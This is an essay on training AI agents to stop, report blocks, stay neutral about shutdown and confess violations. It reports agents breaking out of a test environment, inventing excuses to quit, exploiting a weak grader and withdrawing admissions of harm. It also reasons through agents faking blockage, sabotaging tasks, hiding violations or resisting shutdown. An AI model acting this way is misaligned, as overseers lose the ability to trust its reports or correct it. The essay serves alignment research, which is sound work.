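In this run, a working abort command would have prevented the attack, because the model first tried to stop before it left the test environment. The run also shows that an agent can try to stop and, if it can't, go on to act recklessly. But one run can't show how often agents would use a working command, how often they turn to other targets without one, or whether training had rewarded this persistence. The model was also an early version, trained on a significantly different mix of tasks from later models.

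An experiment with another model offers some evidence that agents use an exit when they have one. Anthropic replayed an incident with an internal research model and told the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. The model quit within four turns in every replay that started when its original target went down. It quit within ten turns in 40 percent of replays that started later, when it was considering whether the internet it had reached was real. The instruction included both a command for ending the task and a promise of no penalty, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

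Developers can test an abort command before each run. The software could also pause the run whenever an agent repeatedly states that it is giving up, even if the abort command fails.

### Quitting too readily

A reward for quitting can also stop an agent from learning. If quitting scores 0.3 and a beginner agent succeeds at 10 percent of its tasks, it scores highest by quitting every task. It then gets no practice, like the beginner driver that stays parked to avoid a large crash penalty. Starting with a low reward for quitting and raising it as the agent improves would reduce this problem.

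An agent also gets a flat reward for stopping whether or not it had a good reason. Mythos 5 already invented excuses for giving up in some training episodes, and a flat reward would probably make this more common.

Anthropic faced this trade-off when it trained Mythos 5. It had made some tasks impossible by adding an obstacle, and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. There was weak evidence that these and similar tasks made the model lazier. Anthropic therefore trained one version with them and one without, and chose the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable.

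It now considers that choice a mistake and no longer believes the tasks were a major cause of laziness. The second version was also penalized for asking unnecessary questions, so the comparison couldn't show which change made it more usable.

In a later experiment, Anthropic continued training a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training on a wider range of such alignment tasks. In simulated tests, this model averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of the severity of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The added tasks taught appropriate boundaries more generally, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding a model for stopping.

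### Checking whether the agent had reason to stop

To reward quitting only when it is justified, a designer can train the agent on pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is solvable, and the other is the same task with something essential missing, such as a file or a permission.

| What the agent does | Solvable task | Blocked task |
|---|---|---|
| Completes it within the rules | 1 | not possible |
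| Reports that it is blocked | 0 | 1 |
| Fails without reporting a block | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks a rule | −1 | −1 |

Suppose that, in a group of eight rollouts on a blocked task, one reports the block, one breaks a rule, and six keep trying until they run out of turns. If their rewards are 1, −1 and 0 respectively, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO gives the report an advantage of +2, the violation −2 and the others 0. Under an outcome reward, a violation that was the only success in its group had an advantage of +2.65.

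These scores may still encourage false reports on hard tasks. Let u be the probability, given what the agent has seen, that the task is blocked, and p its chance of success if the task is solvable. Reporting a block has an expected reward of u, while continuing has one of (1 − u)p. Reporting is therefore better when

u > p / (1 + p)

If p is 0.8, the agent should report a block when it is at least 44 percent likely. If p is 0.1, just over 9 percent is enough. Subtracting 0.5 for a false report raises these thresholds to about 57 and 38 percent.

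But if the agent's only way to stop is to claim that it's blocked, this deduction makes giving up on a solvable task worse than submitting a broken answer. The agent therefore needs a way to report that it couldn't finish without claiming that the task is impossible. A small positive score for such a report would make admitting failure better than hiding it.

The program should check whether the task was solvable at the start. If it checks only whether the task is solvable at the end, an agent can make the task impossible, report that it is blocked and score 1. Opus 4.6 broke its target by accident, but this reward would encourage an agent to do so deliberately.

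For ambiguous requests, asking a question is often better than quitting. In the Bitcoin example, choosing an address at random gives a 50 percent chance of success. If asking deducts 0.1 points and raises the chance to 95 percent, the expected reward for asking is 0.85. An agent can learn this only if the rollout continues after the question and a real or simulated user answers it. If the rollout ends at the question with a score of 0, training discourages the agent from asking.

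### Agents that are neutral about when an episode ends

Rewarding an agent for stopping its own work doesn't ensure that it will let people shut it down. If a longer episode offers more reward, the agent has a reason to prevent shutdown. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) propose training agents to have no preference between episodes of different lengths, but to prefer better results among episodes of the same length.

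Their method, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), runs the same task many times and pays the agent less for lengths that it has already chosen often. In their experiments, the agent collects coins, and the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run in the series, k is how many different lengths the agent can choose from, and N is how many times it has already chosen the current length. The number m is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and λ is 0.9.

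Suppose a run can be short or long, and the agent has chosen short seven times and long three times. Its reward in the next run is multiplied by 0.9², or 0.81, if it chooses short again, and by 0.9⁻², or about 1.23, if it chooses long. The agent can't observe which run it is in or what it did before, so it can't alternate deliberately and does best by choosing at random. Over a series of 64 runs, an agent that collects everything available would earn about 19 points if it always chose the same length and about 67 if it chose each with equal probability.

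In the main test, a run in a small grid lasted four steps unless the agent moved onto a button that extended it to eight. Agents trained with an ordinary reward almost always pressed the button and then took a coin worth 3. DReST agents pressed it about half the time, taking the 3-point coin when they did and a 2-point coin otherwise. On a scale where 1 means both lengths were equally likely, DReST agents scored 0.99 and ordinary agents 0.20. DReST agents collected 90 percent of the coin value available in the length they had chosen, compared with 94 percent for ordinary agents. These figures are averages over ten agents of each kind.

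A real agent can rarely choose exactly when it will be shut down, but it can affect the probabilities. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proves that, under certain other conditions, an agent that only has preferences between runs of the same length is neutral, meaning that it maximises its expected reward while ignoring how likely each length is. For example, suppose an agent expects 2 points from a short run and 10 from a long one, each with a probability of one half. It can give up 1 point to raise the probability of a long run to 90 percent. An ordinary agent does so, because its expected reward rises from 6 to 8.2. A neutral agent doesn't, because it would get 1 point less whichever length occurs.

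In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutrality sacrifices too much performance. If the extra time is legitimate, the neutral agent in this example gives up 2.2 points with no benefit, and the loss can grow without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. The usefulness measure in the grid experiment does not show this loss, because it compares each agent only with the best result for the length it chose. If all coins are counted, DReST agents that choose perfectly would average 2.5 points in the main test, compared with 3 for an agent that always takes the longer run. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely an agent is to resist shutdown without such training, and Thorstad considers the evidence for catastrophic resistance weak.

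Thornley and colleagues accept that neutral agents collect fewer coins, because they consider a preference for longer runs dangerous. They also address the worry that an agent trained to choose lengths at random might resist shutdown at random. They argue that resisting usually requires giving something up, and an agent that is content to leave the length to chance wouldn't give anything up to change the odds. They describe this argument as somewhat speculative.

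An agent that earns reward for being shut down may misbehave so that someone shuts it down, while an agent that is neutral about when the episode ends has no reason to give up reward to make it end earlier or later. But neutrality doesn't teach an agent to quit an impossible task. A designer who wants both would have to ensure that quitting a task doesn't shorten the episode, for example by giving the agent another task in the time left.

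*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended DReST to neural networks and language models. The order of the answer options partly explained some of the earlier language-model results, according to an October 2026 update to a LessWrong forum summary of the same name. The researchers repeated those experiments with larger models and a random order, and report that the models still became neutral and useful in unfamiliar situations. On new tasks, neural-network agents trained with DReST were 11 or 17 percent more useful than ordinary ones, depending on the learning algorithm. If usefulness is still measured relative to the chosen length, this improvement doesn't answer Thorstad's objection.

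### Rewarding disclosure and repair

After a violation, an agent may need to restore a deleted file, cancel an order or tell someone what happened. If the rollout ends at the violation, training can't reward any of this. A designer can instead end the task, so the agent can't earn any more reward for completing it, but leave a few turns for the agent to repair the damage and report what happened.

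OpenAI has tested a form of disclosure that it calls a confession. After answering, the model is asked to list the instructions it should have followed and to assess whether it followed them. A separate grader scores this report only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. An accurate report of good behaviour can also score well, so the model has no reason to break a rule just to confess it. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI researchers who compare the method to an anonymous tip line, except that the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for its original bad behaviour.

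OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction without confessing it 4.4 percent of the time. This figure seems to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. For example, if half the answers had contained a violation, it would be 8.8 percent. OpenAI found that the model missed most of these confessions because it was confused, for instance by ambiguous instructions.

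In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, which became less accurate. Its confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all its violations. OpenAI attributes this to accurate confessions being generally easier to produce than false ones that the grader would accept. The experiments were small, and OpenAI describes them as a proof of concept.

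Confessions reveal violations but don't prevent them. If a forbidden shortcut earns full reward for the answer, training still reinforces the shortcut, even if the model honestly admits to it afterwards. Admitting a problem also may not change what an agent does next. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, when the model conceded that its actions might cause real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent.

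Penalising an agent for violations it confesses would give it a reason to hide them. One compromise is to refund part of the penalty if the agent repairs the damage and reports it. Suppose the program would detect 30 percent of violations without a report. An agent that hides a violation then receives 30 percent of the penalty on average, so the refund must exceed 70 percent to make disclosure worthwhile.

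A large refund for disclosure, however, weakens the deterrent against violations. With a 75 percent refund, an agent that breaks a rule, completes the task for 1 point and then discloses the violation loses only a quarter of the penalty. If stopping safely scores 0.2, the full penalty must exceed 3.2 for stopping to score higher. Withholding the task reward from any rollout with a violation would allow a smaller penalty.

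The program also has to verify the repair. It can compare the final files and settings with a copy from before the violation, and compare the agent's report with the log of its tool calls. The agent should have only the permissions it needs for the repair and no access to the log, since it could otherwise delete the record and be credited with cleaning up. Some harm can't be undone. The Opus 4.6 version could have restored the settings it changed, but it couldn't have restored the privacy of the person whose information it had read, so it could only have reported reading it.
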